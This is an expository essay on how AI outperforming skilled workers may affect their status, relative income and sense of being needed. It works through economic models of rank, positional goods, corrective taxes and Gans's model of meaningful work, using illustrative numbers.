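# Status, relative standing and positional goods when machines outperform people

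## What standing is and how machines could take it away

Standing, or status, is the rank and respect a person has within a group that matters to them. Economists and psychologists study it separately from income because people seem to care about how they rank against others as well as what they can buy. Artificial intelligence (AI) now does some skilled work better than the people who built a living and a reputation on it, and part of the harm to those people may have little to do with money.

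In August 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers about working with the model and interviewed 53 of them (Anthropic, 2025). One, who had been programming for 25 years, called the change "the end of an era" and said that feeling competent at programming was a core part of their professional satisfaction. Suppose this engineer keeps their job and salary while Claude continues to get better at the work. They might still lose the pleasure of writing code, the private sense of being good at something hard, or confidence about the next ten years. They might also lose the respect of colleagues who used to depend on their skill. Of these, only the loss of respect, which the engineer did not mention, is a loss of standing.

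### Income, standing and meaning

A person's absolute income is the amount they earn, which determines what they can buy. Their relative income is that amount compared with the incomes of the people they measure themselves against, who are called their comparison group. A teacher on $60,000 a year whose neighbours earn $45,000 has a high relative income. If those neighbours move out and lawyers move in, the teacher's relative income falls, though the salary still buys the same groceries. The teacher's comparison group probably includes neighbours, siblings and the other teachers at school but not film stars, and it is less obvious whether a comparison group can include a machine.

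Standing need not follow either kind of income. At the same school, one teacher may earn the same as the rest but be the one everyone consults about a difficult class. *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?* (Anderson, Hildreth and Howland, 2015), a review of the psychological research, defines status as the respect, admiration and voluntary deference that others give a person because they think that person can help them reach their goals. Status differs from power because the deference is voluntary. A supervisor who got the job through nepotism can give orders and still have nobody's respect. Status also differs from being liked, since people can be fond of a friend without looking up to them. It depends on the group, so the same person may rank high at work and low at home.

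On this account, status is one side of an exchange. People defer to an expert partly in the hope of advice or help, and only if the expert seems both skilled at something they need and willing to use that skill for their benefit. This suggests a way machines could affect standing, though this inference goes beyond the review. If colleagues can get equally good help from a machine, they have less reason to defer to the expert, even when the expert is as skilled as ever.

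A positional good is one whose value depends on having more or better of it than others. First place in a race is a pure example, and the best-placed house on a street is a more ordinary one. *What is a positional good?* (Tyssedal, 2025) distinguishes several uses of the term. Fred Hirsch, the economist who coined it in 1976, meant scarce goods in fixed or nearly fixed supply, such as old master paintings or seaside land. The economist Robert Frank meant goods that people value largely by comparison, such as a smart suit. The philosophers Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift meant goods whose worth to their owner depends on the owner's place in the distribution, such as education when many candidates want the same job.

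The disagreement affects how to interpret the evidence on income. Even people who care nothing about status will bid for a house by the sea because it is pleasant to live in, and those with the highest incomes will win. So a person whose relative income falls may lose access to the beach without losing anyone's respect, and a finding that people dislike falling behind in income doesn't by itself show that they care about standing. The same ambiguity arises in formal models of rank.

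Finally, an activity has meaning for someone if it seems worthwhile to them. Someone who clears paths alone in a nature reserve may find a lot of meaning in the work but get no income or standing from it.

One event can change any of these and leave the others alone. An equal percentage raise for everyone increases absolute income but leaves every rank where it was. A new job title can change someone's rank without changing their income. Anderson and colleagues cite a survey of 1,500 office workers in which seven in ten would have given up a raise for a more prestigious title, with file clerks preferring to become "data storage specialists". Work can also lose its meaning while pay stays the same, as it did for the Anthropic employee who found a day of prompting Claude neither very fun nor fulfilling. National accounts would not record that loss, as *Creative destruction* (2026) points out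 about people who enjoyed designing computer games and then lost out to AI-made ones. Pay can also hold up while machines get better at the work. Radiologists in the United States earned $571,000 on average in 2025, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*. That figure is good evidence about their income, but it doesn't show whether other doctors think more or less of them than before.

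Some economists and political scientists expect automation to lower some workers' status even where their income is maintained. According to *What is Work For?* (2026), a worker whose job AI changes might stay employed, receive compensating welfare payments and still feel a loss of status and of the other things work provides besides pay. In *Artificial Intelligence, Income, Employment, and Meaning* (2019), the economist Betsey Stevenson reported a poll of 41 leading economists in which nobody disagreed that the gains from robots and AI could be large enough to compensate workers for lost wages. That left open whether governments would actually pay. Writing of people in mid-career, she added that lost income "should be easier to solve than the loss of status". She gave no evidence for the comparison, but there is an obvious argument for it, since a government can send everyone money but cannot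 move everyone up a ranking.

### Four channels

People could lose standing because of AI in four ways: machines could become their rivals, their rank among other people could fall, they could lose a respected role, or they could stop being needed.

A machine acts as a rival when people compare themselves directly with it. Someone who loses to a chatbot at quiz questions every evening may start to feel like a poor quiz player while still being the best in the pub. Top chess players, and lately top mathematicians, have faced this comparison. It hurts only if people see the machine as similar enough to themselves. Jacob Teeny, a psychologist at Northwestern University, illustrated this in Kellogg Insight, its business school's magazine, with the example of his two-year-old, whose struggle with a puzzle gives an adult no reason to feel clever. AI does seem similar enough. Reich and Teeny (2025),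 in *Does Artificial Intelligence Cause Artificial Confidence?*, found that people compared themselves with generative AI, which produces text or images, and became more confident of their own creative ability because they thought the AI was worse at such work. The effect was weaker on factual tasks, where they thought the AI was equal or better.

The result shows a weaker boost rather than a loss, so it is not evidence that people suffer from the comparison. It also depends on a low opinion of AI's creative work, which may not last. Even if people did feel worse about themselves, that would be a loss of self-regard. It would affect their standing only if other people also thought less of them, or if they believed others did.

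Reordering happens when AI changes who ranks above whom. Aditya Agarwal, an early Facebook engineer and later chief technology officer of Dropbox, described it in South Park Commons' *When Your Life's Work Becomes Free and Abundant*. A member of the investment community he runs gave about 20 engineers week-long work trials and found no correlation between years of experience and adaptability to AI tools. If employers start to prize that adaptability, some veterans will drop below people they used to outrank. The trials show how reordering would work, but about 20 of them, reported second hand, cannot establish that it is happening across the industry.

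A reordering also raises some people's standing. In the interviews behind *AI in the Workplace* (2026), all eight service workers expected their social standing to rise, because everyone would know they could work with AI. Of the information technology workers, five expected no change and one expected to lose status because the public would wrongly believe that AI did the work. These are a handful of people's guesses about the future. But when one person falls in rank, someone else rises, so a reordering need not leave people worse off on average. It might if losing status hurts more than gaining it helps, and Anderson and colleagues cite experiments in which people would pay more to avoid losing status than to gain it.

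Sometimes machines eliminate a whole occupation. Before electronic machines, "computer" was a job title for a person who worked out difficult calculations by hand. The blog post *Human computers* (2026) offers these workers as a precedent for programmers, because machines replaced them completely and the idea of a person in that role now seems quaint. Even excellent human computers lost their standing, because the ranking disappeared along with the job. Creative work may be a current case. In *AI and the Fall? of the Creative Class*, Politano (2026) counted more than 200,000 jobs lost in American creative industries over four years, though he considers it extremely hard to prove how many of those losses AI caused, partly because media firms are reluctant to discuss their use of it. When a role disappears, its wages disappear too, so lost standing is especially hard to tell from lost income.

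A worker can also keep a role after the result no longer depends on them. One senior engineer at Anthropic was sad that junior colleagues came with questions less often, but admitted that they got better answers from Claude and learned faster. The definition of status as an exchange helps explain this sadness, because being asked for advice is a common way to receive deference. Anderson and colleagues report that people who want status avoid asking for help, since asking puts them in the lower position. A junior engineer who asks Claude gets help without owing anyone deference, so the senior engineer loses the deference that came with being asked.

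*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a more advanced stage, in which a doctor or engineer is paid to check and vouch for a machine's work instead of doing the work themselves. Such a doctor is still needed as a guarantor, but it isn't certain that patients would respect a guarantor as much as a healer.

### Telling lost standing from other losses

People who talk about these changes usually describe several losses together, so we need a rule for deciding which are losses of standing. A loss counts as one of standing only if it remains when income does not change, and if neither fear of losing income later nor loss of enjoyment explains it.

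Few of the remarks from Anthropic's staff are clearly about standing. The employee who felt they were "coming to work every day to put myself out of a job" may have been worried about future pay. The one who found prompting unfulfilling had lost enjoyment. The senior engineer with fewer questions to answer comes closest, but may have missed the company. Another employee said it was sad to need colleagues less, which is a complaint about friendship as much as rank. The employees also knew that their answers were not anonymous, and those with the strongest views may have been the most likely to volunteer. Interviews of this kind cannot settle whether the employees' standing was at risk.

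A better study would hold pay and the task constant, guarantee future pay, and vary only whether other people learn that a machine did better. Comparable research without machines suggests that being seen to fail hurts beyond the failure itself. Anderson and colleagues cite Dickerson and Kemeny's meta-analysis of 208 studies of the stress hormone cortisol. Tasks in which others might judge a person badly, such as mental arithmetic before an audience, produced responses more than three times as strong as tasks without that element, such as a hard test taken in private.

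The test is probably too strict. Losing respect can make a job less enjoyable and can lead to lower pay some years later, so subtracting all lost enjoyment and all expected loss of income also subtracts some effects of lost standing. The remaining estimate is therefore closer to a minimum than to a full account.

### Whether the desire for status is basic

All this matters more if people cannot easily give up status, as Anderson and colleagues argue. They also argue that the desire for status is a fundamental motive. They set four criteria for calling a motive fundamental and derive nine hypotheses from them.

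The first criterion is that satisfying or frustrating the motive must affect well-being and health over the long term. Across studies of friendship groups, workplaces and neighbourhoods, status predicted well-being with an average standardised coefficient of 0.45, which is large for this kind of research. When business students graduated and moved from classmates to co-workers, their well-being rose or fell with their status. The second criterion is that the motive must drive a wide range of behaviour, and the review's examples range from conspicuous spending to violence after public insults. People who already had high status reacted most strongly to threats against it. If the same is true when machines pose the threat, experts would be among the people most affected.

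The third criterion is that the motive must not be a by-product of another one. Status still predicted well-being after researchers controlled for how accepted and liked people felt. The last criterion is that the motive must be universal. In a study of more than 60,000 people in 123 countries, feeling respected was associated with higher well-being in every region.

This evidence is open to several objections. Much of it consists of correlations and self-reports, and cheerful people may attract respect or imagine that they have it. In the main experiment on well-being, participants imagined meeting someone of high or low status and researchers then recorded how they felt, which is weak evidence about the effects of status over years. Several established theories of motivation leave status out. The paper acknowledges that cross-cultural research is scant. When researchers asked members of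 real groups where they would like to rank, only 55% chose a place at or near the top.

The third criterion is the weakest point when it comes to machines. The paper checks status carefully against the need to belong, but much less against the need to feel competent, which a better machine threatens. The 123-country study found that respect predicted people's feelings more strongly than mastery did. But its measure of respect included whether people felt proud of something, and a person can be proud of a skill that nobody else knows about. Agarwal's case shows why duration also matters. He felt "a profound sadness" after a weekend of watching Claude do what he had spent 20 years learning, but it soon gave way to excitement. By then he had become an investor, so his position no longer depended on writing code.

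The review also leaves open whether people want respect or rank. The 123-country study measured the kind of respect that everyone in a group can have at once, whereas only one person can rank first. In *Striving for superiority*, a laboratory experiment with 226 participants, people felt better when they alone had high status than when everyone had it. If that holds outside the laboratory, many displaced experts would feel they had lost status even in a society that treated them all with respect.

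## Economic models of rank and positional goods

Economic models differ on whether an expert who is outperformed by a machine loses anything besides income. The answer depends on whether people in the model compare average incomes, places in a ranking, or their distance from those above them.

### From Veblen to Frank

Thorstein Veblen's *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899) argued that people earn esteem by displaying wealth, through expensive goods or visible leisure. In 1949 James Duesenberry proposed that the share of income a family saves depends on its position in its local comparison group. That would explain why rich families save a larger share than poor ones at any given time, even though a country's saving rate stays roughly constant as it gets richer. Fred Hirsch argued in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) that some goods stay in fixed supply as the economy grows, so people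 compete for them once they have met their basic needs. Robert Frank argued that comparisons matter more for some goods than for others, which leads people to spend too much on houses and take too little leisure.

Only Veblen's claim is directly about respect. A comparison can make a good less enjoyable without changing anyone's opinion of its owner. Tyssedal's example is headphones that sound worse once their owner has tried a better pair. Hirsch's argument doesn't depend on comparisons.

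### A formula for relative income

A simple way to put relative income into a model is

u = ln(own income) − g × ln(average income of others)

where u is a person's satisfaction and g is the weight they give to other people's incomes. The natural logarithm, ln, makes every doubling of income worth the same 0.69, whether from $20,000 to $40,000 or from $40,000 to $80,000. If g is 0, only absolute income matters, as in most textbooks. If g is 1, only relative income matters, and a rise that everyone shares equally does nobody any good.

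If g is 0.4, a value chosen for illustration and not an estimate, and everyone's income doubles, each person gains 0.69 from their own raise and loses 0.28 because of everyone else's, which leaves 0.42 after rounding. If only the others' incomes double, the person loses 0.28 and would need a raise of about 32% (a factor of 2^0.4) to get back to where they started. Someone on $50,000 would need about $66,000 to feel as well off as before, even though $50,000 still buys as much as it did.

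This formula could describe envy, but it also describes people who never compare themselves with anyone. Suppose people care only about seaside land, with weight 0.4, and factory goods, with weight 0.6, and so spend 40% of their income on land. Because the amount of land is fixed, its price doubles if all incomes double. Everyone ends up with the same plot and twice as many factory goods, a gain of 0.6 × 0.69, or 0.42. If one person's income stays the same while everyone else's doubles, the price of land still roughly doubles. That person can afford only about half as much land, a loss of 0.4 × 0.69, or 0.28.

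The numbers are identical, so even a perfect measurement of g could not distinguish lost respect from lost land. The land example is also relevant to AI, which might make manufactured goods and many services very cheap without creating more coastline. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) models such an economy, in which automation makes reproducible output cheap and people's income from their assets feeds back into demand for a good in fixed supply.

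### Why people overspend, and the tax that would correct it

Frank (2005), in *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses*, asks readers to choose between two worlds. In one, they have a 4,000-square-foot house and everyone else has 6,000 square feet. In the other, they have 3,000 and everyone else has 2,000. He reports that most people choose the second world, but that most would rather have four weeks of holiday when others get six than two weeks when others get one. Frank concludes that housing is more positional than leisure.

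A positional externality is a loss that one person's spending imposes on others by lowering their relative position. *Does Rising Inequality Harm the Middle Class* (Frank, 2004) gives the example of a job interview. If some candidates buy expensive tailored suits, the rest look worse by comparison and have a reason to buy them too. Once everyone has bought one, each candidate has the same chance of getting the job as before, but less money.

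A small model shows how much people overspend. Imagine a society of identical people who each have $100,000 to divide between housing and everything else, including time off. Their satisfaction is

u = 0.5 × ln(own housing) + 0.5 × ln(everything else) − 0.2 × ln(average housing of others)

The last term means that 40% of the value of a house comes from how it compares with other houses. No individual can change the average, so each ignores that term and spends $50,000 on housing. But if everyone agreed to spend the same amount, each person's housing would equal the average, and the weight on housing would fall to 0.5 − 0.2, or 0.3. They would then spend $37,500 on housing and $62,500 on everything else, a ratio of 3 to 5. Every house would be smaller, but they would all still be the same size.

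A tax can produce this result without an agreement. People in the model spend half their budget on housing, including any tax, and half on everything else. They will end up with $37,500 of housing and $62,500 of other things if housing costs 62,500/37,500 = 1.67 times its untaxed price, which requires a 67% tax. The government returns the revenue in equal payments. If a share g of housing's value is comparative, the correct rate is g/(1 − g). Buyers pay for the harm their houses do to other people, much as a factory pays a pollution charge for its waste. Frank used the same analogy to argue for a tax on consumption in *The Frame of Reference as a Public Good* (1997).

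The waste in this example is much smaller than the tax. Moving from $50,000 of housing to $37,500 is worth as much to these people as a 3% rise in everyone's income. If 80% of the value of housing were comparative, the gain from the best tax would be worth as much as a 27% rise. So whether the losses are large, as the title of Frank's paper says, depends heavily on how much of the value of housing is comparative, which can't be derived from theory.

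The right tax on housing also depends on how positional other goods are. If they were all as positional as housing, the two distortions would cancel out and the tax would be zero. If 20% of their value were comparative, against 40% for housing, the tax would fall from 67% to 33%. Similarly, Frank argues that two countries would not overspend on weapons if they cared as much about outdoing each other in living standards as in arms.

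Kashdan and Klein (2006), in *Assume the Positional*, call it shaky to assume that leisure and government activities are much less positional than the things Frank wants to tax. Overcoming Bias' *Mea Culpa* quotes results from two surveys. In a random sample of Swedes, income and cars were highly positional and leisure was less so. The other survey found houses and cars more positional than holidays and insurance, but described positional concern for the latter two as considerable. Frank's distinction seems to hold, but these results suggest a lower tax than would be appropriate if leisure had no positional value.

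Critics could also say that governments should not reward envy. Frank replies that most of the spending race does not come from envy. In the United States, school quality tends to follow local house prices, so even parents who don't care how their house compares must keep up with local spending or send their children to a worse school. This is a good defence of the tax, but it also means that part of the loss Frank measures is a loss of access to good schools rather than of standing.

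### Models in which only rank matters

*Running to Keep in the Same Place* (Hopkins and Kornienko, 2004) models people who care about their rank in the consumption of one visible good, but not about the size of the gaps between ranks. Everyone spends too much on the visible good, as in Frank's account. When society gets richer, almost everyone spends more on display, and a person with any given income is worse off than someone with that income was before.

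Greater equality makes the poor worse off in this model, because when incomes are close together, a little extra spending is enough to overtake several people, and competition for rank intensifies. Hopkins and Kornienko (2009), in *Status, affluence, and inequality*, found that raising the lowest incomes helps the people who receive the money but can harm those in the middle, even if their incomes also rise. A person can gain both income and rank and still be worse off.

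Pure-rank and average-income models differ most in their predictions about income gains at the top. Suppose ten people earn $10,000, $20,000 and so on up to $100,000, and AI multiplies the richest person's income by ten. Nobody's rank changes, so a pure-rank model predicts no loss for the other nine. For the person earning $50,000, however, the average income of the others rises from about $56,000 to $156,000. In the average-income formula with g = 0.4, that person loses 0.41, more than if everyone else's income had doubled.

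Hopkins (2021), in *Cardinal Sins?*, explains why pure-rank models give this result. In these models, people compete only to stay ahead of those below them, so what happens above them doesn't affect their spending. In his alternative model, people care how far their visible spending falls short of the spending of those above them and how far it exceeds the spending of those below. If being behind hurts as much as being ahead pleases, this reduces to a comparison with the average. If people compare themselves only with those above them, higher incomes at the top can raise everyone else's visible spending.

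The evidence favours some role for distance. Hopkins cites two studies in which spending by the rich affected everyone else's spending, contradicting the pure-rank model. He also cites a direct comparison of the two approaches, in which a combination of rank and distance fitted best. Frank notes that the median new American house grew from 1,500 square feet in 1970 to more than 2,300 in 2000, while the median family's real income hardly changed. He attributes this to a cascade in which each income group copies the one just above it. Cheaper mortgages could also have produced larger houses, so the housing figures are weaker evidence than the direct comparison.

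The choice of model affects who gains from a corrective tax. In the pure-rank model, and in Hopkins's model when people enjoy being ahead, everyone can gain from a limit on display. If people compare themselves only with those above them, the limit leaves the rich worse off, because they cause the harm but suffer none of it. Hopkins compares them to a factory that pollutes a river only for those downstream.

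### Ten translators and a machine

The same models can be applied to skill. Suppose ten translators score 100, 90, 80 and so on down to 10 for their work, and a machine scores 120. If only rank among people matters, the best translator is still first of ten and the worst is still tenth. The model therefore predicts no loss of standing, even for someone who used to be the best translator in the world and is now only the best human one.

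The model produces a loss only if the comparison group includes the machine. Whether experts or beginners then lose most depends on how people measure their position. If they care about the share of rivals they beat, the best translator goes from beating all nine to beating nine out of ten, a loss of 10 percentage points, while the worst translator loses nothing because they beat nobody to begin with. If people care about how far they fall short of those above them, averaged over all their rivals, the best translator's shortfall rises by 2 points and the worst translator's by 6.

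Once the machine has passed all ten translators, further improvements cannot lower anyone's rank, but each one still makes the translators slightly worse off if distance matters.

Now suppose the machine is a tool that adds 45 points to the work of the three weakest translators and does nothing for the other seven. The three rise from eighth, ninth and tenth to fourth, sixth and eighth, a gain of nine places in total. The translators previously ranked fourth to seventh fall by one, two, three and three places, also nine in total. The top three keep their places. The group now produces better translations, but the average change in rank is zero.

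When one translator overtakes another, the first has one fewer person above and one more below, and the opposite happens to the second. These changes cancel out across the group, even if people mind being below others far more than they enjoy being above them. The total falls only if people value ranks unequally in some other way. Losing a place might hurt more than gaining one helps, as in the experiments that Anderson and colleagues cite. If it hurt twice as much, the nine places lost would count as eighteen and the group would be worse off by nine. Alternatively, the people who fall might care more about rank than those who rise. If only the top three places carried any honour, the tool would do no harm.

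People also have a reason to trade rank because some care about it more than others. Frank argues that workers who care a lot about local rank accept pay below the value of what they produce to be near the top of a firm, while colleagues near the bottom get more than the value of what they produce as compensation for their low rank. Pay within firms does vary less than productivity, as he predicts, though firms may also compress pay because they cannot measure individual output well. If Frank is right, a translator who falls in the ranking could recover some of the loss through higher pay or by moving to a weaker firm.

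The models differ in which of the four channels from AI to lost standing they can represent:

| What people compare | Machine as rival | Reordering among people | Loss of a respected role | Loss of being needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average income | No, because a machine has no income | Only where it changes incomes | Only as lost income | No |
| Rank | Only if the machine has a place in the ranking | Yes | Only with more than one ranking | No |
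| Distance | Only if people count the machine, and then its lead matters | Yes, through wider or narrower gaps | Only with more than one ranking | No |

The last column shows the most serious gap. People in these models care about goods and position, but not about whether anyone relies on their work. A senior engineer in such a model would lose nothing if juniors stopped asking for advice, as long as pay and rank stayed the same.

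### Whether status competition is mostly waste

Hirsch thought that competition for goods in fixed supply usually leaves people worse off overall. Tyssedal identifies three forms of this competition in Hirsch's work. A good may become crowded, as when so many people move to a suburb that it stops being leafy. It may go to the highest bidder, so that people work longer to afford something that used to cost less. Or it may take longer to obtain, as when applicants for the same number of senior jobs spend more years in education. The third is the clearest case of waste, at least if the extra years teach nothing useful.

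Congleton (1989), in *Efficient status seeking*, argued that status contests can benefit people outside them. According to a summary by the writer Rob Henderson, Congleton distinguished small status games, such as those within a sport or an academic field, from games that involve a whole society, such as the pursuit of wealth. Scientists who compete for prestige produce knowledge and athletes entertain spectators, whereas two mountaineers racing to a summit do little for anyone else. Congleton also thought that societies tend to move away from the most harmful games over time, because outsiders suppress them, as happened with duelling, and because players prefer games that offer something besides rank, such as a charity ball that also raises money.

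Other economic theory supports part of this. *Social status and economic performance* (1998), a survey of the field, describes status as a reward for work that markets underpay, such as basic research. But in the model in *Social Rewards, Externalities and Stable Preferences*, social approval can get people to do more of what helps others but cannot get them to do less of what harms others. Congleton's own cases fit this fairly well, since it took laws as well as changing norms to end duelling. In *The Importance of Social Status in a Rent-Seeking Society* (2024), people can gain status by creating wealth or by fighting over existing wealth. Whether caring more about status is wasteful or useful then depends on how many contestants there are, how secure property is and how much productive work the fighting displaces.

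AI may weaken Congleton's defence if machines can produce the same theorems or medicines as scientists. The scientists' contest for prestige would then no longer benefit outsiders much, and would be more like the mountaineers' race. Sport would be less affected, because spectators want to watch people compete.

Vlad Tarko makes a different case for optimism in *Polycentric status contests* (2026). He accepts that contests for position become more prominent as societies get richer. In his model, however, a rise in the price of a positional good, such as a top rank, gives suppliers a reason to offer alternatives. He concludes that markets tend to break up the worst status hierarchies into competing ones and turn damaging contests into more beneficial ones, while governments often prop up hierarchies that have a monopoly.

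This challenges an assumption Hirsch's argument depends on, that goods in fixed supply have no good substitutes. If the ten translators split into five legal specialists and five literary ones, there are two first places instead of one. But the average translator then outranks two people instead of four and a half, so the split helps only if people care about being first in something and regard the smaller ranking as nearly as good as the larger one. A model with several rankings could also represent the loss of a respected role, because a person whose occupation disappears could move to another ranking.

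Some evidence suggests that people do move to areas where they think they rank higher. *Status Pivoting* (2020) found that consumers who felt outranked by someone richer or of higher status often displayed their success in another area of life where they believed they did better. They tended to convince themselves that success in one area comes at the expense of the other, so the richer person must be worse in the area they had chosen. This shows how people protect their opinion of themselves, but not whether anyone else respects them more.

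Society-wide rankings are harder to leave. Henderson reports that Congleton saw these as the difficult case, because someone who refuses to dress for success may lose income as well as status. New status rankings also don't help people who want land by the sea, because sellers accept money but not reputation. Tarko's argument is therefore more convincing for respect within occupations and hobbies than for wealth, and Hirsch's is more convincing for housing.

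### Growth that crowds out close relationships

Bosworth and Snower (2024), in *Technological advance, social fragmentation and welfare*, add a harm that the other models leave out. They assume that technology makes market goods cheaper to produce but cannot reduce the time friendship takes. In their model, people cooperate within their own group and compete for status with everyone outside it.

In the model, the ablest member of each group decides how far down the range of ability it should extend. Admitting one more person adds companionship but removes someone to feel superior to. When productivity rises, the difference between what the two people can produce and consume rises too, so there is more pride to be had from keeping the weaker one out. The size of the group is

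group size = net value of companionship ÷ (productivity × strength of pride × positional share of goods)

If productivity doubles and nothing else changes, groups shrink by half. People then have more goods, fewer close ties and more outsiders to envy. Growth reduces welfare overall if the share of non-positional goods falls below a threshold.

Bosworth and Snower estimate this threshold for the United Kingdom. They use research on life satisfaction to value the average person's social relationships at £172,019 a year, compare that with a median income of £42,515, and arrive at a threshold of 5.32. A share cannot be greater than 1, so on this estimate growth would reduce welfare whatever people bought, as long as groups were still shrinking. The calculation seems to omit a division by two that their formula requires, but the corrected threshold, 2.66, is still above 1. To convert money into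 satisfaction, they assume that income growth caused all of a 33% fall in Americans' close social ties between 1985 and 2004, which is the effect the model is supposed to explain. The estimate is therefore poor evidence that growth has reduced welfare anywhere.

The premise about time is more plausible, since an hour with a friend still takes an hour. But higher productivity could also let people work less and see their friends more. Frank's argument gives one reason they might not, which is that anyone who works less while others don't falls behind them in housing.

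The model's other main premise, that people do not compete for status with those close to them, conflicts with Frank's evidence. Bosworth and Snower cite experiments in which comparisons with close others provoked weaker reactions. Frank holds that local comparisons matter most, and cites a study in which women whose sister's husband earned more than their own husband were 16 to 25 percent more likely than others to look for paid work. An AI tool that changes the ranking within a close team should do little damage to how its members feel about their standing if Bosworth and Snower are right, but more damage than it would among people who are less close if Frank is right.

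## Economic models of automation when workers want to be needed

The models of rank and relative income cannot represent the loss of being needed. In *Replaceable but Employed* (2026), Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, models that loss directly. He assumes that, besides pay, workers value producing something useful and the difference that their own performance makes. A machine that can do the task doesn't make the output less useful, but it reduces the difference the worker makes, because the output no longer depends on the worker. This happens even if nobody uses the machine.

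How much difference a worker makes depends on what would exist without them. Gans called this alternative the "perceived fallback", according to SmarterArticles' *AI Takes the Meaning First* (2026), a blog post about an earlier version of the paper. Before the machine exists, the fallback might be a worse process, a mediocre colleague or nothing.

In the abstract of that earlier version, Gans attributed much of the harm to publicity. A developer could profit by demonstrating a machine before licensing it, because the demonstration lowered the value of the human alternative. In the current abstract, Gans doesn't mention demonstrations and attributes the harm to the invention itself. If that is right, quieter product launches would do little to prevent the harm.

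### A translator and an unused machine

The following figures are an illustration and not estimates from the paper. A hospital employs a translator whose letters to patients are worth $100,000 a year to it. Without the translator, bilingual staff would produce rough versions worth $40,000, so the translator makes a difference of $60,000. Suppose the value of the job to the translator, in money terms, is

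wage + 0.05 × value of the letters + 0.25 × (value of the letters − value of what would exist without the translator)

The satisfaction of producing something useful is then worth $5,000, and the satisfaction of making a difference is worth $15,000. If the translator's next-best job is worth $60,000 in total, the hospital can fill the post with a salary of $40,000.

Now someone invents a machine that writes equally good letters. The translator's personal difference falls to zero, so the job is worth $15,000 less to them than before. A weaker machine, whose letters were worth $80,000, would still lower the job's value to them by $10,000. Suppose the machine costs $58,000 a year to run. The hospital keeps the translator but must now pay $55,000 to stop them leaving. It pays $15,000 more for the same letters, and the translator is only as well off as before because the extra pay just makes up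 for what the job has lost.

Existing contracts can shift this loss onto the worker. Suppose the translator was earning $50,000 under an old agreement, $10,000 more than the hospital needed to pay. Economists call this extra $10,000 a rent. The translator would now leave at the old wage, so the hospital raises it to $55,000. The translator bears $10,000 of the loss, which is the whole rent, and the hospital bears the other $5,000. If the old wage was $56,000, the job is still better than the alternative, so the translator stays without a raise and bears the full $15,000, with no change in pay or employment statistics.

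### How a developer can profit from a harmful invention

Suppose instead that the machine costs only $45,000 a year to run. It could not have competed with the original translator, who cost $40,000. But the hospital would now have to pay a translator $55,000, so the developer can charge almost that much for access and keep nearly $10,000 a year. If the wage had stayed at $40,000, the developer would have lost $5,000 a year on every post. The $15,000 difference equals the value of the meaning that the invention removed.

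Society is worse off even though the developer makes money. The translator produced letters worth $100,000 and gained $20,000 of satisfaction from the work, but gave up a $60,000 job elsewhere, so the net benefit was $60,000. The machine produces the same letters for $45,000, so the net benefit is $55,000. The table compares each case with the position before the invention and leaves out the cost of developing the machine.

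| Case | Translator | Hospital | Developer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine too expensive to use, wage adjusts | 0 | −$15,000 | 0 | −$15,000 |
| Machine too expensive to use, old wage of $50,000 | −$10,000 | −$5,000 | 0 | −$15,000 |
| Machine too expensive to use, old wage of $56,000 | −$15,000 | 0 | 0 | −$15,000 |
| Hospital uses the machine, wage adjusts | 0 | −$15,000 | +$10,000 | −$5,000 |

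The developer can collect the value of the lost meaning only if wages respond to the loss. If the wage stayed at its old level of $56,000, the hospital would pay up to $56,000 for the machine whether or not translators still felt needed.

Gans also finds that developers can choose to automate the more meaningful, lower-paid task. Suppose the hospital's billing clerk does work as valuable as the translator's, but several colleagues could do it equally well. The clerk gets no satisfaction from making a personal difference and so already earns $55,000. A developer can charge the same for a billing machine as for a translation machine. If the billing machine costs $45,000 to run and the translation machine $44,000, the developer will build the latter. Replacing the translator makes society $4,000 worse off, whereas replacing the clerk would have made it $10,000 better off.

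A hospital that develops the machine itself would take its own higher wage bill into account, but not those of other hospitals. Suppose a large hospital can run the machine for $30,000, which leaves it $10,000 better off than with its translator. Ten smaller hospitals would each have to pay $58,000 to run it, so they keep their translators and must each pay $15,000 more in wages. The large hospital has no reason to count that $150,000. The loss at firms that don't adopt the machine is therefore an externality, whoever invents it.

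### How much the model explains

The example depends on the weight of 0.25 on making a difference. I chose that weight for convenience, and nobody seems to have measured it. According to SmarterArticles, Gans cites a 2024 study of 20 European countries by Nikolova, Cnossen and Nikolaev. The use of industrial robots rose by 389% on average between 2005 and 2020, which corresponded to a 3.5% fall in how meaningful the average worker found their job. That is a small effect for such a large increase. The study also concerns robots that firms had installed, which can change a job in many other ways, so we can't infer from it what effect an unused machine has.

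In my version of the model, a second good translator in the same office reduces the first one's satisfaction from making a difference as much as the machine does. Most bus drivers and many nurses have colleagues who could take over their shifts, so by the same logic they should get little of this satisfaction. If they find their work meaningful anyway, being useful probably matters more than I assumed in the example, and capable machines would reduce workers' satisfaction less.

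It is also debatable whether all of the loss should count as harm. SmarterArticles reports that Gans counts meaning as part of the loss even when it rests on beliefs that a truthful demonstration might correct. A translator who wrongly thought that nobody else could do the job would lose a false belief. But the translator in the example was not mistaken, because the bilingual staff were worse at the job.

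### Being needed, being respected and achieving something

People can be needed without being known or ranked above others. Someone who maintains an obscure piece of software under a pseudonym may take satisfaction in knowing that thousands of programs would fail without it, even though nobody knows who they are. A celebrated surgeon who has retired still has plenty of respect but no patients. Being needed and having standing often go together because people defer to those whose help they need, so an expert could lose both to the same machine. But if workers feel a loss even when their colleagues don't know about the machine, that loss is not a loss of standing.

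Losing rank and feeling less needed also add up differently across a group. When an AI tool reorders ten translators, some gain the places that others lose, but nobody gains the $15,000 of satisfaction that the hospital's translator loses. A machine that matched all ten could make them all feel less needed without changing anyone's rank.

The philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm describe a related loss, the "achievement gap", in *Automation, work and the achievement gap* (2021). *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode* (2024) summarises their view as being that fully automating a task is all but guaranteed to reduce workers' sense of achievement. It cites Scripter (2024) for the qualification that the effect of partial automation depends on what the worker still contributes, and especially on how much autonomy they keep. A translator who uses a machine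 for routine paragraphs but still decides how to convey a frightening diagnosis might lose very little of that sense of achievement, while one who only corrects the machine's punctuation might lose nearly all of it, even at the same salary.

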